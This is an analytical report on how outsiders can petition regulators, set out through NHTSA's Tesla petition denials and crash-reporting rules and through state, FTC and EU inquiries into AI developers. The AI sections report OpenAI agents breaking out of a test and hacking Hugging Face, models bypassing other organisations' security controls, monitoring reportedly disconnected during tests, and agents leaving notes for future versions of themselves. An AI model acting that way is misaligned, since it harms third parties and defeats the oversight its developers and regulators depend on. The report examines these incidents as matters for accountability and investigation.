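A petitioner has almost no chance of overturning a denial in court. The leading case is *Center for Auto Safety v. Dole*, in which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled in 1987 and then reversed itself in 1988. The Center had sued the Secretary of Transportation, Elizabeth Dole, after NHTSA refused its request to reopen an investigation of Ford vehicles.

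Two years before the first ruling, the Supreme Court had made such lawsuits much harder by holding, in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), that judges should normally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. The Court reasoned that an agency can't pursue every violation, and that it knows better than a judge how to spend its staff time and which cases it can win. A judge can still review the refusal if the law supplies a standard for judging it.

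The 1987 panel thought that NHTSA's own rules, which then still contained the "reasonable possibility" test, supplied a standard that courts could apply. A judge could read the evidence NHTSA had and ask whether the agency had sensibly concluded that there was no such possibility, much as judges review other agency findings.

On rehearing in 1988, the court decided that the phrase did not limit NHTSA in that way. Whether the agency eventually issues an order depends on the evidence of a defect, but also on whether it has the staff to finish the investigation and thinks it could defend the order in court. *Chaney* leaves these considerations to agencies. The test therefore gave judges no usable standard, and the court declined to review the denial.

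The 1987 reading is probably closer to how an ordinary petitioner would understand "reasonable possibility". But the argument now matters little, because the 1995 rules expressly let NHTSA consider its resources, its priorities and its chances of winning in court.

Because petitioners cannot challenge a denial in court, they lose a way to get the agency's file as well as the chance to reverse the decision. An agency sued over a decision normally has to give the court the documents it relied on. Suing over a missed deadline may be more promising, because a judge can easily tell whether 120 days have passed. But the most a petitioner could win is a decision, which might be a denial. Petitioners can also file again with better evidence, take the case to Congress or the press, or request the agency's records.

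### The Tesla denials of 2026

NHTSA denied at least three petitions about Teslas in 2026. None of the petitions in this table got an answer within 120 days:

| Petition | Filed | Decided | Time taken | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jeep fuel tanks | October 2009 | August 2010 | 11 months | Granted |
| Tesla sudden acceleration | December 2019 | January 2021 | 13 months | Denied |
| Tesla pedal errors | March 2023 | March 2026 | 36 months | Denied |
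| Tesla electronics | By June 2023 | December 2026 | At least 41 months | Denied |
| Tesla door releases | November 2025 | July 2026 | 8 months | Denied |

Five well-known cases can't give a reliable success rate. NHTSA's case numbers suggest that it handles very few defect petitions. It appears to number them in order within each year, and the one on door releases, opened on December 23, 2025, was number 25-002, apparently the second that year. A careful petition is therefore unlikely to be overlooked among many others, as a complaint can be.

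Costas Lakafossis filed the pedal petition, asking NHTSA to recall every Tesla built since 2013, about 2.26 million vehicles. Lakafossis argued that one-pedal driving encouraged people to press the accelerator when they meant to brake, and proposed a device that would make drivers periodically take their foot off the pedals and use the brake before stopping fully. NHTSA replied that most makers of electric cars offer one-pedal driving, and that it knew of no evidence that the device would have prevented the crashes. It had found "only a handful" of collisions that might fit the theory, and vehicle data showed that the cars had responded correctly to the drivers' use of the pedals.

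That last point doesn't really answer Lakafossis's claim, which was that the controls led drivers into mistakes, not that the cars failed to follow the drivers' inputs. The small number of collisions is a better reason for the denial. But NHTSA's closing summary doesn't give that number, even though the agency had ordered Tesla to state how many relevant crashes, complaints and lawsuits it knew of.

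Kevin Clouse's petition concerned the 2022 Model 3, which has electric door buttons and a mechanical lever for use when the power fails. Clouse alleged that the lever was hard to find and broke a federal standard on door locks and latches. NHTSA found one complaint among roughly 180,000 cars, and it was about the car in the petition. It also pointed out that the standard doesn't require such a lever to be in a particular place or to have a label.

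Although the petition failed, NHTSA confirmed much of what Clouse had described. In its summary, the agency acknowledges that the front lever has no label, that the car has no mechanical release for the back doors, and that a hidden release could trap people in a burning car. A lawyer or reporter can quote all of this as the regulator's own description.

The agency had meanwhile granted a separate petition, received the same month, for a new standard requiring an obvious way out of every vehicle. Clouse had asked whether Tesla broke the existing rules, while the other petitioner had asked NHTSA to change them. When a design is dangerous but legal, and few people have complained about it, a watchdog may do better to ask for a new rule. But granting such a petition only starts the rule-making process, and NHTSA may still decide not to issue a rule. *Tesla's electronic doors are forcing a rethink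 of car safety rules* (Kovac, 2026) estimates that any change could be years away. A petition for a new rule is also less likely to uncover one company's internal tests.

### What a denial can disclose

NHTSA published far more when it turned down Sparks's petition in 2021. Sparks had listed 232 complaints of sudden acceleration, 203 of them involving crashes, and kept sending the agency new ones. ODI asked Tesla for crash data and service histories on the cars in the first 124 complaints, then for information on 83 more, nearly all from Sparks's later lists. Sparks, who had no legal powers, had largely decided which cars Tesla had to report on by choosing which complaints to cite.

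NHTSA obtained recorded data for 118 crashes and published the results. In 97% of the sudden acceleration crashes it reviewed, the driver had pushed the accelerator at least 85% of the way down. In 90% the driver had not braked at all, and in the rest the braking began less than a second before impact. About half the crashes happened within the driver's first six months with the car. Most took place in parking lots, driveways and similar spots. NHTSA concluded that drivers had hit the wrong pedal.

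This was strong evidence against Sparks's theory, but the notice also disclosed two problems with Tesla's crash data that the company had little reason to publicize. While checking the crash recorders, ODI noticed that several Model 3 reports showed the car slowing down when it was speeding up, and vice versa. Tesla confirmed that its reporting software had got the sign wrong and told NHTSA that it had fixed the error in a later version. In one crash, the recorder had also missed a late brake press that appeared in the car's own log. Anyone using an old Model 3 crash report in a lawsuit would want to know about both problems.

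The notice left room for doubt because Tesla was the source of much of the data, and for 99 of the 217 crashes ODI reviewed, it either could not get recorded data or did not obtain it. In 2023 another petitioner asked NHTSA to reopen the case, alleging that an electronic fault could make the cars accelerate. NHTSA denied that petition on December 4, 2026 (Lee-Jones, 2026, *NHTSA Rejects Tesla Sudden Acceleration Recall Petition*). It found nothing to connect the theory with the incidents and again thought driver error was the likely cause. Before deciding, it had requested more information from Tesla. NHTSA now holds whatever Tesla sent, so a watchdog can request it under FOIA, though Tesla may have marked much of it confidential.

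## Asking officials to investigate an AI developer

NHTSA has to rule on a defect petition, even if it takes three years and denies the petition, but no American agency has to rule on an outsider's request to investigate a frontier AI developer. State attorneys general and the FTC can compel AI companies to hand over records, and since August 2026 Alabama, California and the FTC have all demanded them from OpenAI. But these officials choose their own cases and don't have to explain why they did not act on a request.

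### Who has to answer

A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer and usually enforces its consumer protection laws. Anyone can complain to one about an AI company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, matters most because only his office can sue for penalties under SB 53. No California statute requires the office to decide on a complaint by a given date or publish its reasons for not acting. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and the office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, according to Fortune (2026).

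The FTC's rules let any person or organisation request an investigation by sending a signed statement of the alleged violation, with any evidence they have. This is about as easy as filing a defect petition, but the rules don't require the FTC to reply. The agency mainly pursues conduct that is unfair or deceptive to consumers, so a watchdog should compare what a company told its customers with what it did. For example, a complaint that a company said it tests every model for a particular danger but didn't test this one is much stronger than a complaint that the model is dangerous.

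In the EU, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the makers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. The Commission can fine a company that refuses, or that gives misleading answers, up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Only companies that build products on a model have a right under the Act to complain about its maker. Everyone else can complain to a national market surveillance authority, which polices products in one country and generally doesn't supervise the models. A watchdog can still write to the AI Office, or send evidence to the Act's panel of independent scientists, who can formally alert the Office to a dangerous model, though an alert doesn't oblige the Office to open a case. If the Office never replies, the watchdog can complain to the European Ombudsman, who can criticise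 the Commission but can't overrule it.

European privacy law offers the closest equivalent to the defect petition. People who think a company has mishandled their personal data can complain to a national data protection authority, or have a non-profit do it for them. They can take the authority to court if it doesn't report on progress or the outcome within three months. They can also challenge a rejection in court, which a defect petitioner in the United States can't do. The Austrian privacy group noyb filed such a complaint against OpenAI in April 2024, after ChatGPT gave the wrong birth date for a public figure. A complaint might be justified if an AI agent copied customer records from a hacked server, but it wouldn't be if the agent escaped from a test without touching anyone's data.

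| Who receives the request | Duty to decide | Deadline | Duty to publish reasons | Power to compel records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NHTSA (defect petition) | Yes | 120 days, often missed | Yes, for a denial | Yes |
| State attorney general | No | None | No | Yes |
| FTC | No | None | No | Yes |
| EU AI Office | No | None | No | Yes |
| EU data protection authority | Yes, on the complainant's own data | Three months for a progress report | No, but it must tell the complainant | Yes |

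All five bodies can get a company's records. NHTSA differs from the other American bodies and the AI Office because it must answer an outsider's request to investigate.

### The Midas Project's allegation about Astra

The Midas Project renewed its accusation in September 2026, with better evidence. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose in May. The framework sets out "risk tiers" for four dangers: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI committed to assessing each new model for all four and assigning it a tier from one to three, with different safeguards at each tier (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

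The group compared this promise with OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, for three releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July, and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the cards mentioned a tier or had a section matching any of the four categories. All of this evidence was public. The group was well placed to notice the gap because it already tracked changes to companies' safety policies, and breaches of them, on a dashboard described in The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

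OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" it had complied with SB 53. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, and had given Astra the framework's highest rating for cyber risk. OpenAI called this framework the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. The Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control.

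OpenAI's reply is reasonable on cyber risk but doesn't address the complaint about loss of control. But a system card can't show whether OpenAI assigned the tiers internally without publishing them. An investigator could find out by asking for the assessments and checking their dates. Unpublished assessments might not be much of a defence, since SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of them with each new model. The law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

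The February accusation was easier for OpenAI to dispute because it rested on unclear wording rather than a missing document. It concerned extra safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune reported that OpenAI said the safeguards applied only to models that combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, but admitted that its framework's wording was "ambiguous".

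A watchdog should also check which framework the law enforces. OpenAI faces SB 53 penalties for breaking its newer framework. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that monitors OpenAI's corporate restructuring, calls this framework a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework. The newer framework largely covers models that OpenAI releases to outsiders, while the Preparedness Framework also covers models that the company uses internally. A watchdog worried about an unreleased model therefore has fewer enforceable promises to cite.

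Bonta has acted against OpenAI, but over its security incidents. His office opened an investigation in September after OpenAI agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It served a subpoena at the end of that month (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). In November it sued, alleging that OpenAI had knowingly developed and tested models without adequate safeguards (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). Bonta doesn't have to say whether the missing tiers played any part in these actions, or whether the Midas Project was right. If the group could have filed its analysis as a defect petition on September 14, the day Fortune reported it, it would be due a decision by January 12, 2027.

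### What officials asked OpenAI for

After the Hugging Face incident, some officials wrote letters and others issued subpoenas. A company may decline to answer a letter if it is willing to accept some bad publicity, but a court can enforce a subpoena. The company can ask to have the subpoena narrowed or thrown out, so even a subpoena may take months to produce anything.

In a letter dated August 3, fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records but didn't request any of them (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). The categories include everything about the intrusion, the company's internal reviews of it, earlier break-ins by its models, and staff complaints about safeguards. The attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop testing its models on advanced hacking and told it to protect whistleblowers.

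A request to preserve records is useful because judges can penalise a company that destroys evidence when it can foresee a lawsuit. After this letter, OpenAI could hardly claim that it didn't expect one. Without such a request, a company might delete AI agents' logs, which can be enormous, to save space.

Alabama, one of the fifteen, issued a subpoena on August 20 under its law against deceptive trade practices. The Alabama Attorney General's Office's *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) contains 16 requests, which cover:

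- all documents about the July intrusion and the testing that led to it, including how OpenAI found out
- all material on the unreleased model involved
- every network, account, credential, database and device that the intrusion touched
- the damage it did to anyone
- the safety measures for that test, and OpenAI's policies for keeping its tests safe in general
- the names of everyone at OpenAI who was involved
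- the names of everyone who had raised concerns about the safety of model testing, with the related documents
- other incidents in which OpenAI's models broke into systems or used login details they had found online
- any notes that agents left for future versions of themselves, and what OpenAI did about them
- all tests that prompt models to attempt advanced hacking

OpenAI had until 10 a.m. on September 14 to reply. Alabama also required the company to describe any relevant documents it no longer had, list any it withheld as legally privileged, and state under oath that its search was complete.

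Most of the requests begin with "all documents" or "all materials", and Alabama defined "relating to" to mean relevant in any way. OpenAI could reasonably object that this covers a large part of its files. NHTSA's letters to Tesla also asked for totals, such as the number of crashes or complaints, which made them easier to answer and more useful to outsiders. Alabama didn't ask how many times OpenAI's models had broken into something.

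With the names of staff who raised concerns, Alabama could interview them as witnesses. A watchdog may find such people harder to reach. OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with outside evaluators, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report cited in Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. One of them had been the company's contact for METR and Redwood Research, the two research groups examining the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies.

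Members of Congress asked for some of the same information by letter. On August 10, Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, led dozens of members in asking OpenAI and Anthropic for logs of their recent security incidents and answers to a list of questions. Casar could not compel a reply. House committees can issue subpoenas, but chairs from the majority party normally control that power, and Democrats were in the minority.

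Both companies replied anyway, without releasing their logs. On August 31, OpenAI mostly pointed to material that was already public: a conference talk, a blog post, the reports by METR and Redwood, and technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog. Two days later Casar (2026) wrote back with a list of what was still missing. OpenAI had not said how often its models had reached the internet without permission, though it acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" in a footnote. It also had not addressed reports that monitoring systems were disconnected during earlier tests, or said what happened to the credentials and data its models took. METR and Redwood had described the models' instructions and scoring incentives, but nobody had published the instructions and incentives themselves.

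According to *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026), Anthropic failed to fully answer most of the questions it was asked. It did not say how many times in the past year a model in use inside the company had acted outside its container (the restricted environment it was supposed to stay in), or whether Anthropic had told anyone. Casar gave OpenAI and Anthropic until September 15 to give fuller answers.

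Casar had asked OpenAI how many times its models had overstepped their limits, and how many of those events it had disclosed to anyone. OpenAI later gave a partial answer in a September 30 update, which said it had notified 100 outside organisations about its models' misbehaviour, Duball reported. It had notified them when a model bypassed their security controls, might have disrupted an online service, or otherwise harmed their websites or services.

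The FTC had begun looking at AI companies before the Hugging Face incident, according to *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026). On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, which are its version of a subpoena. Each was more than 50 pages long and asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The request for marketing material makes sense because the FTC has to show unfairness or deception. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026).

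### What reached the public

The public got the most from Casar's letters, although they had the least legal force. Casar's office posted links to both companies' replies, so anyone could see which questions they had answered and which they had avoided. A watchdog that can't compel a company to answer can still ask a friendly legislator to write to it, and should also ask them to publish the reply. Questions that call for a number, a date or a yes or no work best because evasions are easy to spot.

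Alabama published its subpoena, and reporters learned from an unnamed source what the FTC had asked for. In either case, nobody has to publish the company's answers. Alabama's questions reveal less than NHTSA's follow-up letter on phantom braking, which drew on Tesla's own records. Alabama took its most striking details, such as the notes that agents left for future versions of themselves, from a Reuters article and OpenAI's blog.

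The subpoena's categories are still a good template for a watchdog's request to any public agency that dealt with the incident. The watchdog could also ask the recipients of OpenAI's 100 notices for their copies, which they can share. OpenAI's models had also got into government websites in Australia and the United States, and public records laws cover many government bodies.

### Why investigators keep records secret

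Investigators have practical reasons to keep a company's records confidential. A company that learns what they have found can prepare its witnesses or explanations to fit, and an employee who spoke up might face retaliation. Publishing internal emails would also punish a company that may have done nothing wrong. Firms also tend to hand over trade secrets more readily when they expect the government to keep those secrets confidential.

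The law supports this secrecy, sometimes permanently. FOIA's Exemption 7 lets federal agencies withhold law enforcement records whose release could interfere with a case. The FTC Act exempts from FOIA the material that a company supplies under a civil investigative demand, or voluntarily to avoid one, even after the investigation ends. California exempts its attorney general's investigation files from its public records law, and its courts have held that this kind of exemption can outlast the investigation. State officials can face criminal charges for revealing confidential business records obtained by investigative subpoena, except in limited circumstances such as testimony in court.

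NHTSA shows that an agency can investigate publicly. It posted its letters to Tesla while investigations were under way, and this doesn't seem to have stopped it from getting data from the company. But NHTSA is usually looking for a faulty part and wants a recall, while an attorney general may be trying to prove that a company lied. An attorney general therefore has a stronger argument for secrecy, though it hardly applies to simple totals or to records of incidents the company has already admitted.

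Some records become public before an investigation ends. If a company petitions the FTC to narrow or cancel a demand, the petition becomes public, except for any confidential parts, and may quote the FTC's questions at length. A lawsuit produces a public complaint, as California's did in November.

Officials can also bargain for disclosure in advance. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, they secured 20 concessions, including an annual public report on its progress toward its mission. In September, Not For Private Gain published a list of what the first report should contain, such as how OpenAI's safety committee learned of security incidents and what it did about them. OpenAI still has a lot of freedom over how much to put in the report.

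### The risk of political or weak investigations

One argument against giving outsiders a right to petition is that they will misuse it. A competitor could file a petition to damage a rival, or a campaign group could file one mainly for publicity, and an official with a grudge could use either as an excuse to investigate. An investigation burdens the company even if it is eventually cleared. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors the FTC's investigation could bring significant costs and force changes to its models.

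The worry about politics is serious. On October 26, the day Anthropic pitched its share offering to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from its executives. Anthropic had just warned investors that it would probably keep facing disproportionate government scrutiny, and Curi thought the demand appeared to support this. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, also co-chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force. But OpenAI got a similar demand for documents, and the FTC said that people at other AI companies had received demands to testify.

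Officials can also investigate watchdogs. The FTC's investigation covers METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour. In August 2025 a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the press, after finding that the agency was probably retaliating for the group's reporting.

But none of these investigations needed a petition. Officials can already open an investigation for good or bad reasons without telling the public which. A petition procedure like NHTSA's would require petitioners to state facts that point to a violation, and would require the agency to publish its reasons for denying a petition. Published reasons can also protect a company. When NHTSA denied the sudden acceleration petition in 2021, it blamed the drivers, not Tesla's cars.

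An AI petition could be required only to name the model, quote the legal duty or published promise, and identify the document or event that appears to breach it. The Midas Project's September allegation would meet this test because anyone could check it against three system cards, but a letter that only called OpenAI reckless would not. NHTSA seems to get a few defect petitions a year, and an agency that received thousands about AI would need a stricter test or a much larger staff.

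NHTSA's rules wouldn't be enough to deal with political motives, however, because they require the agency to publish its reasons only when it denies a petition. A company facing a politically motivated investigation needs to know why the agency granted one. An AI law should require published reasons for both decisions. A judge, a reporter or the company's lawyers could then compare those reasons with the evidence in the petition, although the requirement can't make officials impartial.

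## Making car makers report crashes

Two federal reporting systems require car makers to send NHTSA crash information even if nobody has complained or filed a petition, so the agency can investigate problems it might otherwise miss. Early warning reports cover claims of death, injury and damage for most kinds of vehicle. The Standing General Order covers crashes in which the car was driving itself or helping the driver. The public can see part of what companies file under each system.

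### Early warning reports

Congress created early warning reports in November 2000, after Firestone tires failed on Ford Explorers. The Center for Auto Safety (2011) links those failures to more than 300 deaths. Lawmakers wanted NHTSA to notice similar patterns of failure sooner.

Companies that make at least 5,000 cars, trucks, motorcycles or trailers a year must file full reports every quarter, according to NHTSA's *Proposed Improvements to Early Warning Reporting Data* (2023), a report to Congress. The threshold is 500 for emergency vehicles, 100 for buses and 15,000 per product line for tires. Every maker of child seats must report. Smaller companies file only when they receive a claim or notice of a death. The reports cover vehicles up to about ten years old.

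Car makers have roughly two months after each quarter ends to file their reports. Reports for the first quarter of 2026 were due on June 3, according to NHTSA's *Early Warning Reporting*, so a claim that a maker received in early January could take five months to reach the agency.

The legal reference site FindLaw reproduces the rule for cars. A maker must report a death or injury in the United States if it receives a claim, or a notice blaming a possible defect. If nobody makes a claim or blames the car, even a fatal crash need not appear. For each incident the maker lists:

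- the make, model, model year, fuel type and vehicle identification number
- the date, and the state or foreign country
- the number of people killed and injured
- up to five codes for the parts that allegedly contributed, and for any fire or rollover.

Code 01 means steering, for example, and 18 means speed control. The form has no space to describe what happened.

For less serious problems, makers mostly send totals for each part of property damage claims, consumer complaints, warranty claims and field reports, which are written accounts of failures from staff, dealers and fleet owners. They must also send copies of some field reports, but not those from dealers. NHTSA automatically keeps some of these categories confidential, but not death and injury reports, as its *Compendium for Motor Vehicles having an Annual Production of 500 or more* shows. Outsiders can read death and injury reports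 partly because the advocacy group Public Citizen sued.

### The Camry that went over a cliff

In February 2007, Bulent Ezal was about to park a 2005 Toyota Camry in California when, by the Center's account, the car suddenly accelerated. It went over a curb, through two fences and down a 70-foot cliff, killing Ezal's wife. Toyota's early warning entry gave the car, the date, the state and one death, and listed the service brake, air bags and seat belts as the parts involved.

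The Center's director, Clarence Ditlow, described the entry in a 2011 letter to Attorney General Eric Holder. The Center thought Toyota should have coded the crash under speed control. Toyota may have coded only the parts that the claim named, since the rule requires car makers to report what "allegedly contributed" to a crash. Either way, anyone searching for sudden acceleration under speed control would have missed it. Ditlow also cited a Toyota 4Runner that rolled over after a steering part broke, injuring three people. Toyota coded that crash as a rollover and a power train problem, but not as a steering problem.

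A watchdog should search under several codes and treat each entry as a lead. The date, state and model may be enough to find a news story or a lawsuit that explains what happened.

### How NHTSA follows up a death claim

NHTSA has the same problem with these brief entries, so it sends makers follow-up letters about selected incidents to ask for the original claim, the police report, any data from the car's crash recorder, and the maker's view of the cause. It selects incidents by severity, the part involved, and whether it already has a related complaint. In 2021 it asked about every fatal incident but only 18% of those that caused injuries but no deaths.

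NHTSA had requested records less often in the past. The Center found 301 early warning reports through 2009 that it could link to sudden acceleration in Toyotas, and NHTSA had requested records on 16 of them.

Even that comparison took the Center months to make. NHTSA posted online its letters from ordinary defect investigations, but not its letters about early warning claims. When the Center requested those records under FOIA in November 2009, NHTSA estimated a 135-day search and a fee of $55,000. The Center then asked only for a list of the inquiries and received it the following April. A list is a good first step in any large records request, because it is cheap to produce and shows which files are worth asking for.

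Ditlow wanted NHTSA to publish all of these letters so that outsiders could correct the makers' mistakes. His own letter gave an example from the 1970s, when NHTSA closed an investigation of leaking General Motors carburetors partly because GM predicted that failures would decline. Consumer groups surveyed owners and found that the leaks had continued. NHTSA reopened the case and obtained a recall.

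Safety Research & Strategies (2015), a firm that investigates vehicle defects, found that two manufacturers had failed to report some death and injury claims to NHTSA. In 2015 the Transportation Department's auditors criticised ODI for having no procedure to check that makers' reports were complete. ODI's investigation chiefs considered the data inconsistent and "of little use", according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Audit Reports*.

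In its 2023 report, NHTSA found that total counts of complaints and field reports were among the least useful data and the most laborious to compile, while reports on individual incidents were among the most useful. It proposed monthly reporting of deaths and injuries, a longer reporting period for older cars, and more detail on each claim.

NHTSA also proposed that makers list the possible safety problems they were investigating internally and update the list every two months. A public list would be very valuable to a watchdog, because it would show what to ask about before anyone had confirmed a defect. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the car makers' trade group, opposed the idea in *Auto Innovators Comments On NHTSA's May 2023 Report To Congress*. It argued that no rule could define when an internal investigation begins, since a small quality concern can gradually turn into a safety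 issue. Manufacturers had warned NHTSA in 2001 that a duty to report investigations might discourage companies from starting them.

The worry that requiring a list would discourage investigations is reasonable, but a list is at least workable. NHTSA had already required one from Hyundai, Kia and Daimler Trucks in 2020 settlements. NHTSA's death and injury reports were still quarterly in 2026.

### The Standing General Order

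Early warning reports are poorly suited to automated driving because they don't show whether a car had an automated system, and they depend on somebody making a claim. In June 2021 NHTSA issued the Standing General Order under its power to demand reports from "any person". The current version is the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

The order binds only the companies it names, which numbered 106 in May 2026. They include car makers such as Honda, suppliers such as Nvidia, and companies that operate self-driving vehicles. The order covers two kinds of technology. A Level 2 driver assistance system can steer and control speed together, but the driver must keep paying attention. Tesla's Autopilot is Level 2, and so is its Full Self-Driving software for private owners, despite the name. An automated driving system is designed to do all the driving, at least in some conditions,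 as in a robotaxi. Prototypes of these systems count even with a safety driver on board.

A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended. Without that window, a company could leave out a crash because the driver had grabbed the wheel a moment before impact. Tesla uses a window of only five seconds in its own published safety statistics, as Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal pointed out in a letter (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

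The car itself doesn't have to hit anything. If it brakes suddenly and allegedly causes two other cars to collide, that counts too.

| What happened | Level 2 driver assistance | Automated driving system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death, or anyone taken to hospital | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| An air bag went off | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
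| A vehicle needed towing | No report for this alone | Within 5 days |
| Property damage only | No report | By the 15th of the next month, with an exception for some minor crashes |

The exception is for crashes with no more than $1,000 of expected damage in which another vehicle hit the automated car.

The deadline runs from the day a company receives "notice", which includes a news story, a lawsuit or an unproven allegation. The company must report without waiting to check whether the allegation is true, and update the report if it later learns something important. Companies that fail to report fully or truthfully risk the same fines as those that ignore an information request. The cap on these fines had risen to about $139 million by 2025.

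Anyone can download the reports as a spreadsheet, which NHTSA updates monthly. According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the reports include the company, the vehicle, the month, the road conditions and what the car hit. NHTSA removes personal information, the exact date and the last six digits of the vehicle identification number.

### What changed in June 2025

The third amendment took effect on June 16, 2025. It reduced what companies had to report and extended the deadline. Previously they had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital or involved a pedestrian or cyclist. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains that the one-day deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, though the agency often didn't follow up for several days. The longer deadline makes little difference to outsiders, who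 wait for the monthly file anyway.

Other changes deprived outsiders of more information. Companies no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because a vehicle needed towing, or to report many minor robotaxi crashes. A fall in reports after June 2025 may therefore reflect the new rules rather than fewer crashes. Companies also no longer have to confirm each month that they had nothing to report, so a missing report can mean either that a company had no crashes to report or that it didn't file.

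NHTSA needs approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to collect information on this scale. Federal law generally excuses companies from answering a collection that lacks a valid OMB number. The last approval, from March 2023, ran for three years. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice of May 26, requested three more years on the 2025 terms. A watchdog can check the status of the request in OMB's public register under number 2127-0754. Tesla was still reporting crashes that happened in September 2026.

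The order expires in April 2028, three years after NHTSA amended it. NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation, which would give outsiders another chance to ask for changes. The agency has already turned down requests to add mileage and near-misses to the reports and to have the reports checked independently.

### The three fields a company can black out

NHTSA settled most disputes over secrecy in advance. The order tells companies that nearly everything on the form is not confidential and that the agency intends to publish it, so they can hardly say later that they expected privacy. A company may claim that only three fields contain confidential business information:

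1. the version of the automation software or system
2. whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, such as the roads and weather for which the company designed the system
3. the narrative, which describes the crash in words.

To claim secrecy, a company ticks a box beside the field and sends NHTSA a letter justifying the claim. In the narrative, it must also put brackets around the words it wants to hide. NHTSA withholds the material from the public until its chief counsel decides the claim. Even state transport departments get only the redacted version.

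### Two Tesla crashes in the public file

According to Tesla's narrative of a September 2026 robotaxi crash in Dallas, the car drove over a pothole near a work zone at about 29 mph with two riders on board, and one of them later reported seeking medical care. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*, an entry in an online registry of such incidents, includes this narrative. The data fields record the crash as a collision with a fixed object and a minor injury involving hospital treatment, so a reader who saw only those fields might think the car had hit a pole.

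In Vineland, New Jersey, a 2021 Tesla Model Y crossed a highway median, hit a tree and slid into oncoming traffic, killing a 68-year-old man in another vehicle. Those details come from outside the federal data. Police said that the driver had lost control and didn't mention driver assistance. Tesla confirmed in its report to NHTSA that its driver-assistance system was engaged, but redacted its account of the crash (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*).

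The blacked-out report leaves several questions open:

- Did the system steer the car off the road, or had the driver already taken over? "Engaged" covers the whole 30 seconds before the crash.
- Did the car warn the driver or try to brake?
- Was it using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving, and which version?
- Had Tesla designed the system to work on that road in those conditions?

Tesla wrote the Dallas narrative and may have left things out, but a reporter can check its details with the riders or the city.

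Tesla also used to black out the narratives in its robotaxi crash reports. In February 2026, Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* gave the total, but outsiders could not tell how many of the crashes were the car's fault. In May 2026, Tesla refiled all 17 reports on its robotaxi crashes up to then with the narratives restored, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*.

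Some of the restored narratives were favorable to Tesla. In six of the 17 crashes, somebody else hit the robotaxi while it was standing still. But in eight, the robotaxi struck a stationary object, such as a chain, a pole or a parked tow truck, and in two of those a remote operator was driving. One operator drove the car "up the curb and made contact with a metal fence", according to the report quoted in Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. A count of crashes would not have revealed the problem with remote driving.

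Tesla did not extend this openness to its customers' cars. It still redacts the narrative in 99.9% of its Level 2 reports, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, last updated in October 2026. It also hides the software version and the operating conditions in nearly all of them. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives.

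### What outsiders found anyway

Electrek, a news site that often criticises Tesla, has used the remaining fields to identify nine fatal crashes. It converts the time in Tesla's report to local time, then looks for a news story with the same city, vehicle and outcome. It also checks that no other crash that month matches the report. None of the original news coverage had mentioned driver assistance.

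In Moraine, Ohio, local outlets said a sedan had killed a motorcyclist but did not identify the car as a Tesla. Tesla's report showed that it was a Model X with driver assistance engaged. In Clute, Texas, a driver died after leaving the road. The report gave the car's speed as 104 mph, which had not appeared in public accounts.

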